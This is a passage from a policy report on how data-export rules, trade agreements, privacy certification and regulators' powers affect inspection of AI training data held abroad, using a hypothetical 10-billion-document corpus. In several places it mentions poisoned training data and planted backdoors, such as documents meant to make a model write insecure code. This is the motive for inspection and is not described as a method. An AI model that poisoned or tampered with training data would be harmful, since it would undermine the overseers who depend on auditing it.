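American chip controls probably affect where Chinese developers take their training data more than any data rule does. Alibaba and ByteDance rented computers in Southeast Asia because of these controls. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an interim final rule on this remote use of advanced chips. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as an effort to close a loophole.

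The rule should leave Chinese developers with fewer places abroad that have suitable computers to process their data, though it does not stop anyone from carrying hard drives of data to Malaysia.

Developers who cannot get chips abroad may train on whatever hardware they have in China. Their data would then never leave the country, which would satisfy China's data export rules but prevent outside inspectors from checking it, as Malaysian inspectors could have done if the drives were in a Malaysian data centre.

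## Data Free Flow with Trust, privacy certification and trade agreements

Many governments that restrict data exports have also promised one another to keep data moving across borders. These promises range from a non-binding slogan to binding treaty clauses, some of which could limit what a regulator may demand from a foreign AI developer.

### From Davos to the OECD

Shinzo Abe, then Japan's prime minister, proposed "Data Free Flow with Trust" (DFFT) at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2019. He argued that data should cross borders freely, under protections for privacy, security and intellectual property that make people willing to share it. At the G20 summit in Osaka that June, which Japan chaired, 24 signatories, including the United States, the EU, China and Russia, agreed to pursue international rules on digital trade. India, Indonesia and South Africa declined to sign. Because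 the phrase promises both openness and protection, governments with very different laws could accept it without changing those laws.

The G7 then took up the idea, endorsing it under the British presidency in 2021 and the German presidency in 2022 (Tan, 2025, *Realizing Data Free Flow with Trust*). In 2023, under Japan's presidency, it agreed to create a permanent body, the Institutional Arrangement for Partnership. In *Data Free Flow With Trust*, Taro Kono (2025), Japan's digital minister at the time, explains that he wanted technologists as well as officials in the discussions, and a structure that would outlast any one summit.

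The G7 ministers placed the body at the OECD because of the organisation's earlier work on privacy and data, according to the text reproduced in the Digital Agency's *Institutional Arrangement for Partnership (IAP)*. The agency's planning chart, *IAP Structure Chart* (2023), shows a secretariat inside the OECD and a working group of officials and outside experts for each project. The agency's *Digital Minister Kono attended the OECD Ministerial Council Meeting 2024* (2024) reports that by May 2024 the arrangement consisted of an Expert Community and a committee of governments. China and Russia, which had signed in Osaka, are not OECD members, so the move narrowed participation to governments that already agreed on many issues.

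DFFT imposes no obligations, so a regulator can't cite it to gain access to a dataset. The OECD defines it as a concept embodying an "international policy drive". By late 2026 its main results were institutions and the discussions they host. The OECD's *Data flows and governance* describes the Expert Community as a space where stakeholders can inform responses to practical problems. Japan's advisory committee on the subject held its third meeting in March 2026, according to the Digital Agency's *International Data Governance Advisory Committee*. ITIF (2023), a Washington think tank that favours open data flows, had called for an "empowered secretariat" and a stock-take of governments' promises. Two years later, Tan still considered the idea difficult to turn into policy.

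The OECD's work on AI training data is research, not a DFFT commitment. CADE's *OECD publishes policy paper on mapping data collection mechanism for AI training* describes a paper that the OECD's Digital Policy Committee approved in July 2025. The paper sorts collection methods into types, including information from users, voluntary donations, commercial licences, open datasets and web scraping. Most of the invented corpus would fit these categories. A shared vocabulary has some value, since inspectors in Seoul and Dublin could then mean the same thing by "licensed data". A separate OECD group, described in *AI, Data & Privacy*, brings AI developers and privacy specialists together to discuss policy, but neither the group nor the paper gives anyone access to a dataset.

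### The OECD declaration on government access

The OECD did produce one text about what governments may do with data that companies hold. On 14 December 2022, 38 countries and the EU adopted a declaration on government access to such data, according to Eurojust's *OECD Declaration on Government Access to Personal Data* (2023), a guide from the EU's agency for cooperation between prosecutors. The declaration is not legally binding. It sets out seven principles drawn from laws the members already had:

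1. Legal basis: published law sets the purposes, conditions and limits of access.
2. Legitimate aims: access must be necessary and proportionate, and governments may not use it to suppress dissent.
3. Approvals: officials need prior approval, under stricter rules where the intrusion is more serious.
4. Data handling: only authorised staff may process the data, under security and internal controls.
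5. Transparency: the rules are public, and oversight bodies report on how agencies follow them.
6. Oversight: impartial bodies such as courts, parliaments or independent authorities check compliance.
7. Redress: people can seek a remedy for violations.

The declaration's principles apply when governments pursue law enforcement or national security. That scope reflects the dispute over American surveillance behind the *Schrems* cases. The principles would not usually cover a safety inspector searching a training set for a backdoor. The declaration would not help an inspector in any case, because it limits existing government powers and creates no new ones.

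The OECD declaration on government access to personal data can still affect where training data goes. DLA Piper's *OECD countries limit government access to personal data* (2022) suggests that companies could cite it to regulators when justifying a transfer. A French publisher sending its archive to Mexico could mention Mexico's signature in its transfer impact assessment, although a regulator would care more about Mexican practice. Digital Policy Alert's *Declaration on Government Access to Personal Data held by Private Sector Entities* does not list China, India, Brazil or Singapore as signatories, so companies cannot use this argument for transfers to those countries, where much of the world's data labelling is done.

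The declaration also leaves open some of the easiest ways for a state to obtain training data. EPIC's *OECD Countries Adopt Agreement on Government Access to Personal Data* (2022) points out that the declaration only notes calls for further work on data that governments buy, data that is publicly available, and data that companies hand over voluntarily. An intelligence agency could buy a scraped dataset from a broker, or accept chat logs that a developer volunteers, without clearly falling under any of the seven principles.

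### How privacy certification works

The Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules (CBPR) System is the closest thing to DFFT now in use. Companies can choose to have their privacy practices certified against a common standard, and some countries accept the certificate as a legal basis for transfers. The scheme began in 2011 under APEC, a forum of Pacific Rim economies. In April 2022, seven of the participating economies, including the United States, Japan and Canada, set up a separate Global CBPR Forum to open the scheme to the rest of the world. Australia, Mexico and Dubai's financial centre have since joined as members.

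The global version of the CBPR certification started in June 2025 with about 100 certified companies and grew by 30% in nine months, according to the Global CBPR Forum's *Global Forum Assembly (GFA) Chair Annual Report* (2026). That is roughly 130 companies, compared with more than 3,700 organisations in the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. Japan, Singapore, Bermuda and the Dubai International Financial Centre recognise the certificate for data transfers.

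If the Californian developer of the 10-billion-document corpus applies, it first assesses itself against the standard's 50 requirements, which cover matters such as notice, consent, security and complaints. Companies that certify or renew from April 2027 will have to meet 57. According to the Global CBPR Forum's *Updates to the Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules System Strengthen Global Interoperability*, the additions include risk assessments, notifying people affected by a breach, and keeping records of how the company processes personal data.

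The developer then chooses a certifier, which the scheme calls an "accountability agent". Agents in the United States include TRUSTe and BBB National Programs, while Singapore uses a government body. The Global CBPR Forum's *Accountability Agent Recognition Application* requires agents to avoid conflicts of interest. An agent may charge for certification, but it may not also sell the same client advice on its privacy practices. The Forum recognises a new agent for one year, then renews that recognition for two years at a time.

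To obtain the certificate, the developer fills in a questionnaire and supplies supporting documents. The agent checks the answers, sends a report listing anything the developer must change, confirms the changes and certifies the developer. The Forum lists the developer in a public directory, and the developer must confirm every year that it still complies.

A user with a complaint normally starts with the developer. If that fails, the user can complain to the agent, which must have a process for investigating, and then to the national privacy authority. The agent can order a correction, suspend the company's right to display the seal, publicise the violation, withdraw the certificate or fine the company. It refers possible breaches of law to the authority, which for this developer is the Federal Trade Commission. If the evidence is abroad, the commission can ask for help from a foreign counterpart,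 which gives it "on a discretionary basis". The Global CBPR Forum's *Policies, Rules and Guidelines* (2024) expressly avoids creating binding obligations between countries.

### Do the certifiers look at training data?

A certifier could inspect a training corpus, but the scheme doesn't require it to. The initial assessment must verify the company's questionnaire and "may also include" interviews, website scans or inspection of the company's personal data system. Under the Global CBPR Forum's *Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules System (CBPR) Program Requirements*, the certifier verifies most answers by checking that the company has a written policy or can describe a procedure. On whether the company collects data lawfully and fairly, the contested point about scraping, the certifier must obtain the company's own assurance that it knows and follows the relevant law.

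The 8 billion crawled pages would receive even less scrutiny. Companies need not notify people or offer them a choice when collecting information that is already public. The developer can also choose what its certificate covers, so it could certify the system that holds its customers' accounts and leave out the training pool. The Forum only encourages companies to apply the same practices to data outside the certificate's scope.

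If the certificate did cover the 600 million user documents, an agent would look for privacy failures. The requirement closest to data poisoning is that the developer must require its contractors to protect personal information against unauthorised "modification". That should cover a labelling firm whose staff rewrite chats. But the agent only has to confirm that the developer took reasonable measures, such as putting the duty in a contract. The agent does not have to compare the labelled chats with the originals.

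The record-keeping requirement has more potential. From 2027, certified companies must keep records showing that their processing complies and be able to produce them on request. These records could show an inspector each stage as chats move from a user's phone to a storage site and then into a training set. They will not identify individual documents unless the company chooses to record that much detail.

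GDPR certification provides stronger inspection rights than CBPR. An importer certified under the GDPR must accept audits and inspections by European authorities and comply with their decisions, according to the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities' *Comparative analysis of core elements of GDPR certification* (2024). Under CBPR, the power to investigate comes from each member's domestic law. But when the G7 authorities compared the two in the first half of 2024, nobody had yet approved a European certification scheme for transfers.

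According to the same analysis, CBPR defines a privacy enforcement authority as a public body responsible for enforcing privacy law, with power to investigate or prosecute. The definition doesn't mention independence, so *Trump v. Slaughter* leaves CBPR intact even though it threatens the EU-US framework. The lack of an independence requirement makes CBPR more durable but gives foreigners less reason to rely on it.

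### Three clauses in trade agreements

Unlike DFFT and CBPR, trade agreements place binding duties on their signatories towards one another. Two examples are the USMCA, between the United States, Mexico and Canada, and the CPTPP, a Pacific agreement whose members include Japan, Canada, Australia, Vietnam and, since December 2024, the United Kingdom. Both contain versions of the same three clauses.

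| Clause | USMCA | CPTPP |
|---|---|---|
| Free data flow | Governments may not "prohibit or restrict" transfers that a business needs | Governments "shall allow" such transfers |
| Exception | Measures "necessary to achieve a legitimate public policy objective" | Measures for such an objective, if no more restrictive than it requires |
| No forced localisation | Governments may not make a business "use or locate computing facilities" in their territory | The same ban |
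| Exception | None in the clause itself | The same public policy exception as for data flow |
| No forced disclosure of source code | Covers source code and "an algorithm expressed in that source code" | Covers source code of "mass-market software" only |
| Exception | Regulators and courts may require it for a specific inspection or case | None for regulators in the clause itself |

The public policy exceptions also require that a measure not be arbitrary discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade. Both agreements also borrow general exceptions from the World Trade Organization's (WTO) agreement on services, including those for human health and the enforcement of safety laws. A separate exception allows a government to take measures "it considers necessary" for its essential security.

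The clauses apply to some data export laws, such as Vietnam's requirement for government approval to export "core data". If another CPTPP member complained, Vietnam would have to show that its approval system served a legitimate objective and restricted transfers no more than that objective required. That could be hard, because Vietnam's data categories are broadly worded.

### Could a duty to open training data breach them?

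Suppose Canada, which belongs to both agreements, bars anyone from offering a frontier model there unless the developer lets Canadian inspectors search its whole training set. A Californian developer objects, and the US government takes up its case under the USMCA.

The source code clause probably does not protect training data, though it is the obvious one for a developer to invoke. A web page or a chat is not source code, and a collection of documents is not an algorithm, which the USMCA defines as "a defined sequence of steps". The developer could argue, perhaps correctly, that its choice of data is its most valuable secret, but the clause does not protect secrets in general. Model weights are a closer case because they determine how the software behaves, but training produces them as numbers, and nobody writes them as source code.

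A dispute would start when the inspectors asked how the corpus was produced, because the filters that removed most of the original documents are programs, and an inspector may need to read their code. Canada would have two replies. First, the ban applies to demands for a program's code as a condition of selling "that software", and the developer sells a chatbot, not its filters. Second, regulators may require code for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination". An inspection of one named model should qualify, but a rule making every developer deposit its code in advance probably would not, because it would not be tied to a specific case.

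A Japanese developer would instead invoke the CPTPP, whose version of the clause has no exception for regulators. Canada would argue that the filters are not mass-market software, since the developer never sells them. If that failed, Canada could invoke the general exception for safety laws.

Whether the data flow clause applies depends on how Canada designs the inspection. If its officials travel to California or log in from Ottawa, the law doesn't stop any data from crossing a border. If Canada held back Canadian users' chats until an official had searched them, it would be restricting a transfer and would have to show that the restriction was necessary. The United States would reply that the developer could lodge a hash commitment before export and let inspectors examine the same data later. Canada's best answer is that a hash can reveal later tampering but not a document planted before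 the hash was made, and that an inspection after training comes too late to keep that document out of the model. This is reasonable, but it would not justify delays longer than the search takes.

Canada would have a weak legal case for requiring the developer to keep a full copy of the corpus on servers in Canada, because this is close to the plain meaning of forced localisation and the USMCA clause has no public policy exception. The government might have a stronger case if it held the copy itself. Both agreements exclude from their digital chapters "information held or processed by or on behalf of a Party", along with measures about collecting it. Read broadly, that exclusion could protect any law under which a regulator gathers training data. An arbitration panel might resist this reading because it would let governments avoid the source code clause by collecting the code.

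Canada could also invoke the national security exception, which covers measures a government "considers necessary" and so leaves much of the judgment to Canada. The exception would fit well if the search were meant to find backdoors planted by a hostile state. The danger is that other governments would make the same argument with worse motives.

However it designs the law, Canada should apply it to its own developers too. A duty that fell only on foreign companies would look like protection for local ones, and both agreements forbid such discrimination in several places. A law that covers everyone, sends inspectors to the data and requests code only for a particular inspection would probably not breach either agreement. No panel appears to have ruled on these clauses, so this conclusion rests on their wording.

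Only governments, not developers, can bring cases under the digital chapters, and a panel can't strike down a Canadian law. If Canada lost a case and kept the law, the United States could withdraw trade benefits of similar value.

### The argument over the clauses

Supporters of the clauses first argue that they promote growth. Tan cites the joint OECD-WTO study, which estimates that if every country adopted open data rules with safeguards, global exports would rise by 3.6% and output by 1.77%. Low and lower-middle-income countries would gain most, with output up by more than 4%. Removing existing localisation laws would add only about 0.18% to global output. These figures support open borders better than they support secrecy towards regulators, because the scenario with the large gain includes safeguards, and a dataset can still cross a border after an inspector has seen it.

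The secrecy argument is stronger for AI. A developer that opens its corpus to officials in twenty countries has to trust all of them, and some of those governments own or favour its competitors. The clause exists because companies had this experience with source code, which a state could demand as a condition of market access and then pass to a local firm. The filters and mix of sources behind a training corpus may be worth more to a rival than most of the documents, which anyone can crawl.

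Critics such as the South Centre, a research body for developing countries, argue that governments gave up powers before they knew what they would need them for. The USMCA dates from 2018, before regulators had reason to think about poisoned training data. Its wording leaves room for inspections, as the Canadian example suggests, but officials can't be sure how much. A trade ministry's warning of a possible dispute may be enough to weaken a bill, especially in a small country that depends on the American market. The critics are right about this effect, but clearer exceptions may be a better remedy than removing the clauses, because removal would also let governments demand code for bad reasons.

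The EU has moved in that direction. Its trade agreements ban specified forms of data localisation but let each side adopt whatever privacy safeguards it considers appropriate, so the GDPR does not have to pass a necessity test. Its agreement with New Zealand, in force since 2024, lets regulators and product certification bodies see source code before or after a product is sold, including to check for bias. Canada's problem with the word "specific" would hardly arise under that text.

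American policy has been less steady. The United States promoted all three clauses for years, but in October 2023 the Biden administration withdrew its support for them in the WTO's digital trade talks, saying that Congress needed room to decide how to regulate technology companies. President Trump has returned to attacking foreign limits on data flows. In February 2025 he told officials to consider tariffs in response to them, and in a trade agreement signed that October, Malaysia promised not to demand source code from American companies as a condition of doing business. But his administration has kept the Justice Department's limits on sales of Americans' data, which it would defend as a security measure.

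The WTO has no general rule on free data flow, localisation or source code. The members negotiating on electronic commerce settled a text in July 2024 that covers matters such as electronic signatures and spam but leaves out all three subjects. Governments that want those rules have to find them in smaller agreements, such as the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, which Singapore, Chile and New Zealand signed in 2020 and South Korea later joined. Tan lists China among the seven further applicants. China's screening of data exports would be difficult to reconcile with a strict promise of free data flow, so admitting China would test how much such a promise means.

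## Which authorities can demand to see training data held abroad

Permission to send data abroad is separate from the power to inspect it. An adequacy decision lets data leave without giving anyone in Europe a right to see it afterwards, and transfer contracts add audit rights only over the data sent under them. The 8 billion crawled pages in the hypothetical corpus probably don't count as exported, but a European authority may still be able to demand to see them, because its powers depend on whether the GDPR binds the developer, not on how the data travelled. These broader statutory powers are hard to use against a company whose servers and staff are in another country.

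### What Article 58 allows

Article 58 of the GDPR gives every supervisory authority in the EU the same investigative powers. An authority can:

- order a company, or its representative in the EU, to supply any information the authority needs for its tasks;
- carry out a data protection audit;
- obtain access to all the personal data and other information it needs for its tasks;
- enter the company's premises and examine its equipment, as far as national procedural law allows.

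The first three powers do not depend on where the data is stored. If the GDPR covers the Californian developer's training, an authority could order the developer to give it access to the whole corpus, including documents without personal data if nobody can separate them out. The fine for refusing can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion would risk a fine of up to €400 million even if nobody had shown that it misused data.

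An authority's power to enter premises stops at the border, so an Irish official has no authority to enter a data centre in Oregon. But if engineers in a Dublin office can open the training data from their computers, the authority can examine those computers and has a good argument that it may also examine any data accessible from them.

The authority must also be acting within its role of enforcing data protection law. That role clearly includes checking the corpus for medical records, but probably not searching it for documents that would make a model write insecure code.

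### One lead authority or thirty

A company that operates across the EU normally deals with one lead authority, which the Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) defines as the authority of the country where the company has its main or only establishment. The lead authority investigates and drafts a decision, and the other authorities concerned may object. If they cannot agree, the EDPB decides, as it did over Meta's fine.

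In an opinion of February 2024, the EDPB took the view that a company's European headquarters counts as its main establishment only if it decides why and how the company uses the data, and can have those decisions carried out. An office in Dublin is therefore not enough to secure a single lead authority. The Californian developer's Irish subsidiary might meet the condition for users' chats, which would make the Irish authority the lead. But if managers in San Francisco decide what the crawler collects, there may be no lead authority for the crawled pages, and authorities in any of the 30 EEA countries could investigate them separately. More authorities could then ask to see the data, but a small one may face a very large company alone.

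A developer with no establishment in the EU never has a lead authority. If the GDPR applies because the developer serves or monitors people in the EU, it must usually appoint a representative there. The representative keeps records of the developer's processing and must answer an authority's orders for information. In the EDPB's view, however, the authority cannot make the representative pay for the developer's own violations, so the authority may have nobody within reach to fine. For example, authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands have fined Clearview AI, an American company that scraped billions of photos of faces, more than €90 million in total, but the company has acted as if European law does not apply to it.

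### DeepSeek in Italy and Germany

DeepSeek, a developer based in Hangzhou, had no EU establishment when its chatbot became popular in Europe in January 2025. On 28 January the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, asked two DeepSeek companies what personal data they collected and whether they kept it in China. It also asked what they had trained their models on and, if they had scraped the web, how they had informed the people concerned. It gave them 20 days to answer.

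The companies replied almost immediately that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The law did apply, because they were offering the chatbot to people in Italy. The app disappeared from Italian app stores on 29 January. The next day, the Garante called the reply completely insufficient, ordered the companies to stop processing Italian users' data and opened an investigation.

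In May 2025 the Berlin authority asked DeepSeek to meet the EU's conditions for sending users' data to China, stop sending it, or withdraw the app from German stores. DeepSeek did none of these. On 27 June the authority reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The two companies then had to review the report and decide whether to remove the app.

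Neither authority appears to have seen any of DeepSeek's training data. The Garante asked the right questions, but its only effective response to a refusal was to restrict the service. The Berlin authority's complaint concerned users' data in China, not the training corpus. The measures also had little effect on the model's availability, because DeepSeek publishes its weights and anyone in Europe can run them without the app.

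DeepSeek has since become more cooperative. The Irish authority lists it among the developers it has supervised, and in October 2026 the British regulator named it among ten that had made or promised changes. The risk of losing European customers may have contributed. South Korea had some success with the same kind of pressure in 2025. Its regulator suspended new downloads in February, found that DeepSeek had been sending users' prompts to a company affiliated with ByteDance, and allowed downloads again in April.

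### What supervision has consisted of

The Irish authority has the most experience with large developers. In September 2026 the Data Protection Commission (2026) published an account of its work between 2021 and 2025 on about 180 AI products and services from companies including Apple, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X. By May 2026, a quarter of its engagement with companies concerned AI, and 79% of that AI work concerned generative AI, according to Linkomies's *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*. The authority itself started 57% of its engagements with multinational technology companies in 2025, according to Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report*.

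This supervision is voluntary and separate from formal inquiries. A company describes a planned product, and the authority assesses the plan and usually issues recommendations. The most common topics were whether "legitimate interests" gave companies a legal ground for training and whether companies told people enough about it. *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that 72% of the supervision team's decisions involved transparency problems. Some companies had withheld details for reasons they thought legitimate, such as keeping fraudsters from learning how a detection system worked. The authority says its supervision significantly improved companies' legal grounds, transparency, protection of children and restraint in collecting data.

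The authority worked from documents. It lists thousands of pages of briefings, risk assessments, security measures and compliance papers, and mentions no datasets. If "thousands" means fewer than 10,000, the average is at most about 55 pages per product. Such documents can show that a developer plans to remove phone numbers from its corpus, but checking whether the plan worked would require searching the corpus.

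Supervision has the advantage of coming early. In the weeks before 4 December 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) learned that several companies planned to train models on private messages and emails that AI agents could open on a user's behalf. The people who had written to those users would probably never have known. *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) reports that the companies have committed not to do this. The DPC has also promised to make sure they keep that commitment. To do so, it would need to search the training data, or the logs of what went into it, for text from inboxes, because further briefings couldn't confirm that the companies had complied.

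The Irish authority has been tougher with X. In August 2024 it went to the Irish High Court to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. X agreed to stop using posts it had collected between 7 May and 1 August, and made that commitment permanent in September. In April 2025 the authority opened a formal inquiry into Grok's training on European posts. In February 2026 it opened another into sexualised images of real people that Grok had generated. The authority can compel access to data in a formal inquiry, so the training inquiry is the case most likely to lead to investigators examining a dataset. Nothing announced so far suggests that the authority has used this power.

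Britain has its own version of the GDPR and its own regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). In 2025, the ICO set up a supervision programme for foundation models, the general-purpose models that other products are built on. It chose 11 developers based on their risk of breaking the rules, their share of the British market and their use of higher-risk training data (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). It paused its work on one of them, xAI, after opening a formal investigation into Grok.

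On 8 October 2026 the ICO announced that the other ten, among them OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek, had made or promised changes. These include clearer information for the public, easier ways for people to exercise their rights and stricter assessments of safeguards, according to DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026). None of these changes involves opening a training set, and the published accounts do not mention the regulator inspecting one. The ICO also told the government that developers find it technically difficult to comply with data protection law while training models the way they do now.

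An authority can't rely on documents alone to check training data for sensitive information such as health records and religious beliefs. The law generally forbids companies to process such data unless a specific exception applies, and Jameson, in *Mind the gap*, notes that none of the exceptions fits model development neatly. The EDPB's draft guidelines on scraping suggest that leftover sensitive data may escape the prohibition, but only if the collection resembles a search engine's and is unintentional, the developer had real difficulty foreseeing it, and the developer takes steps to stop the data from spreading. The EDPB accepts that developers often can't tell what a crawl has picked up until afterwards, so an authority would have to sample the crawl itself to check whether only a small residue remains.

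### The EU AI Office

The AI Act gives the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, sole responsibility for enforcing the Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models. The AI Office's enforcement powers took effect in August 2026, as Buza and Vaithyanathan (2026) report in that month's *Global Digital Policy Roundup*. It can use them in stages:

1. Request information. The office may demand the technical documentation that developers must keep, and any further information it needs to assess compliance.
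2. Evaluate the model. It may do this if the information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model through its programming interface or by other technical means, including its source code.
3. Require measures. It can tell a developer to comply or reduce a risk, and can restrict the model's sale in the EU or have it withdrawn.

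The EU AI Act applies to anyone who puts a model on the EU market, wherever they train it or keep the data. Most developers outside the EU must appoint a representative there who holds the technical documentation and responds to the AI Office. A developer that withholds information, refuses access or supplies misleading information can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

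The AI Office's power to demand the training data is less certain. The provision on evaluations mentions access to the model and its source code but not the training data. A developer could argue that legislators would have said so if they wanted inspectors to search 10 billion documents. The AI Office could answer that its power to request "any additional information" covers samples, search results or the full dataset where nothing less would show whether the documentation is true. The AI Office has the better argument for samples, since a request for information can reasonably include examples of what a document describes. Demanding the full dataset would be riskier, and a court would probably ask whether a narrower request would be enough.

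The AI Act also gives the AI Office no power to enter a general-purpose AI developer's premises. The Commission's consultation on procedural rules for enforcement, which Buza and Taha list for October 2026, is a chance to settle some of the practical details. For instance, if an evaluation has to happen on a developer's own machines in California, the parties need to know who may attend, what the inspectors may take away and how long the developer has to arrange it.

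For one product, ChatGPT, the Commission may also be able to demand training data under the DSA. In August 2026 it designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, so OpenAI must meet extra duties by the end of January 2027. The DSA lets the Commission inspect the premises of such services and order them to provide access to, and explanations of, their databases and algorithms. It can use these powers only to check compliance with DSA duties, such as assessing the risk that a service spreads illegal content, but training data could be relevant to several of them.

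| Authority | What it can demand | Entry to premises | Maximum fine for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU supervisory authority, under the GDPR | Information, personal data and anything else its tasks require | Yes, in its own country | €20 million or 4% of turnover |
| ICO, under British law | Information and access to data and equipment | Yes, in the UK | £17.5 million or 4% of turnover |
| AI Office, under the AI Act | Documents, information and access to the model | No | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
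| European Commission, under the DSA, for the largest services | Information, databases and algorithms | Yes | 1% of turnover |

### Laws that stop or force disclosure

The law where a company stores its data may forbid it to comply with a foreign order. Under Article 48 of the EU's GDPR, for example, a foreign court judgment or agency decision requiring a company to disclose personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance.

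The EDPB adopted draft guidelines on Article 48 in December 2024 and the final version in June 2025. They concentrate on requests that foreign authorities send directly to private organisations in the EU, as A&O Shearman's *EDPB calls for alignment between GDPR and EU digital legislation* notes. Without a suitable agreement, an organisation may still answer in exceptional cases, but it needs both a legal ground for disclosing the data and a ground for the transfer under Chapter V. If a South Korean safety agency ordered a Paris developer to hand over its chat logs, the order would have no force in France by itself, and the developer would have to justify each disclosure as if it had chosen to make it. The guidelines also consider an American parent company that receives an order at home and asks its European subsidiary for the data. The subsidiary needs a ground for that transfer, as for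 any other.

China's rule is stricter. Article 36 of the Data Security Law forbids organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored in the country to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without approval from the Chinese authorities. Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law repeats the ban for personal information. In Chinese usage, "law enforcement" includes regulators that impose administrative penalties, so a European supervisory authority and the AI Office probably count.

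The American CLOUD Act of 2018 requires providers of communication and cloud services to hand over customers' data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it, if investigators have a proper warrant or order. Congress passed the act while the Supreme Court was considering Microsoft's refusal to give American investigators emails stored in Dublin. If a French developer rents storage in Paris from an American cloud company, the FBI could therefore obtain its training data, and the cloud company would face conflicting obligations under the warrant and Article 48 of the GDPR.

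The CLOUD Act serves criminal investigations, so it is of little use to safety inspectors. It also lets the United States sign agreements under which foreign police can order data directly from American providers in serious cases. Britain and Australia have such agreements in force. British police might use theirs to find someone who had sabotaged a dataset, but the ICO could not use it to check how a developer trained a model.

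### A request for a corpus in China

Suppose a Hangzhou developer keeps its training corpus of 10 billion documents in China and offers its chatbot in Germany. Berlin's data protection authority wants to know how many medical details the developer scraped from German websites, so it orders the developer to give it access to the 300 million German-language pages in the corpus. The order is valid under the GDPR, and the authority sends it to the developer's representative in the EU.

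The developer has to ask Chinese authorities for approval. The Data Security Law sets no deadline for an answer and requires officials to handle foreign requests under treaties or on the basis of equality and reciprocity. The EU has no treaty with China that covers data protection investigations. A Chinese regulator seeking data held in Berlin would be in much the same position under Article 48 of the GDPR.

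If the developer hands over the pages without approval, it risks a fine of up to 1 million yuan (about $140,000) under China's Data Security Law, or up to 5 million yuan and the loss of its business licence if the consequences are serious. The maximum fine for handing over personal information is 5% of annual turnover, slightly above the GDPR's 4%. The size of the fines probably matters less than which country can collect them, because the developer's staff, bank accounts and servers are in China, while in Germany it may have only a representative who forwards its post.

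The authority has two better options than insisting on the pages. It could ask for a description of the German sources and the filters that the developer applied. Strictly speaking, this needs approval too, because the Data Security Law defines data as any record of information, but Chinese officials are more likely to allow it. The authority could also ask where else the corpus is stored. If the developer trained its model in Malaysia, it may still have a copy there. The ban on disclosure covers only data stored in China, so the developer would not need approval under that ban to share the Malaysian copy. Other Chinese rules might restrict what the company does with it, and Malaysian law would apply.

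If everything else fails, the authority can ban the developer from processing German users' data and report the app to the app stores, and the AI Office can restrict the model's sale. The 300 million pages would still be abroad, and the authority would still not know what they contain.

### A request for a corpus in the United States

Now suppose the corpus is in Oregon and belongs to the Californian developer, and the Irish authority wants to check that it contains no private emails. The United States has no general equivalent of China's Article 36, and the Justice Department's rule on bulk data does not apply because Ireland is not a country of concern.

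The authority should send its order to the developer, not to the cloud company that stores the corpus. The Stored Communications Act, which the CLOUD Act amended, generally bars an American provider from giving the contents of a customer's files to a foreign government that has no agreement with the United States, but the developer can hand over its own files. The 600 million user documents need more care, since a chatbot company may itself be a provider that holds its users' communications. Courts have not settled this, but the ban is less likely to cover chats that users have allowed the company to train on.

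The developer would probably object to the size of the request. The obstacle is legal rather than technical, since a one-gigabit connection could carry the corpus of about 38 terabytes to Dublin in three and a half days. Any measure under Article 58 must be proportionate, and a full copy would give the authority the developer's trade secrets and the personal details of millions of people unrelated to the inquiry. The authority's staff have a duty of professional secrecy, but they could answer the question with much less exposure by searching for email headers and signatures on the developer's own machines.

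If the developer refused even that, the authority could fine it and collect the money from its European business. Clearview has no European business to collect from. The authority could also ask the US Federal Trade Commission for help. Under the US SAFE WEB Act of 2006, the commission may use its investigative powers on behalf of a foreign agency if the conduct resembles something American consumer law forbids. The Irish authority and the commission have had a cooperation agreement since 2013. A broken promise not to train on private emails would fit the act's condition well because the commission treats false privacy promises as deception, while training without a legal ground under the GDPR would fit poorly because American law does not require such a ground. The commission's authority to help expires in September 2027 unless Congress renews it.

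## Provenance records: what developers must keep and what those records can show

Inspectors with access to a training corpus can read its documents, but the text alone seldom shows where a document came from. To trace its origin, they depend on records that the developer, or someone earlier in the supply chain, made at the time. Data flow rules produce a few such records as a by-product. Transparency laws aimed at AI developers produce more, and these laws apply wherever the developer stores the data.

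### What a full record holds

Take one of the 8 billion crawled pages in the invented corpus, an article from a newspaper in Lisbon. A full record might look like this:

| Field | Entry for the article |
|---|---|
| Source address | The article's page on the newspaper's own site |
| Time of collection | 11 March 2024, 04:12 UTC |
| Handlers | A non-profit archive's crawler, then the developer, which copied the archive in May |
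| Licence | All rights reserved, but the site's robots.txt file, which sets out what crawlers may copy, allowed this crawler on that day |
| Fingerprints | One hash of the page as it arrived, another of the text that the model read |
| Changes | Software removed the menus and adverts, and a filter masked a phone number |
| Origin | Publisher in Portugal, web server in Germany |
| Storage | Virginia, then Oregon |

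The record needs one hash of the original page and another of the changed version, because changing a single comma produces a completely different hash. An inspector who applies the listed changes to the original page, then hashes the result, should get the second hash.

A single "country" field would hide the fact that an article's publisher, its server and the people in it may all be in different places, each of which matters to a different rule. Whether an exporter was bound by the GDPR depends on the publisher, whereas China's export rules depend on where a company gathered the data.

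Storage space is a weak reason for leaving records out. At 500 bytes each, 10 billion records would fill 5 terabytes, about an eighth of the size of the corpus.

### How the records disappear

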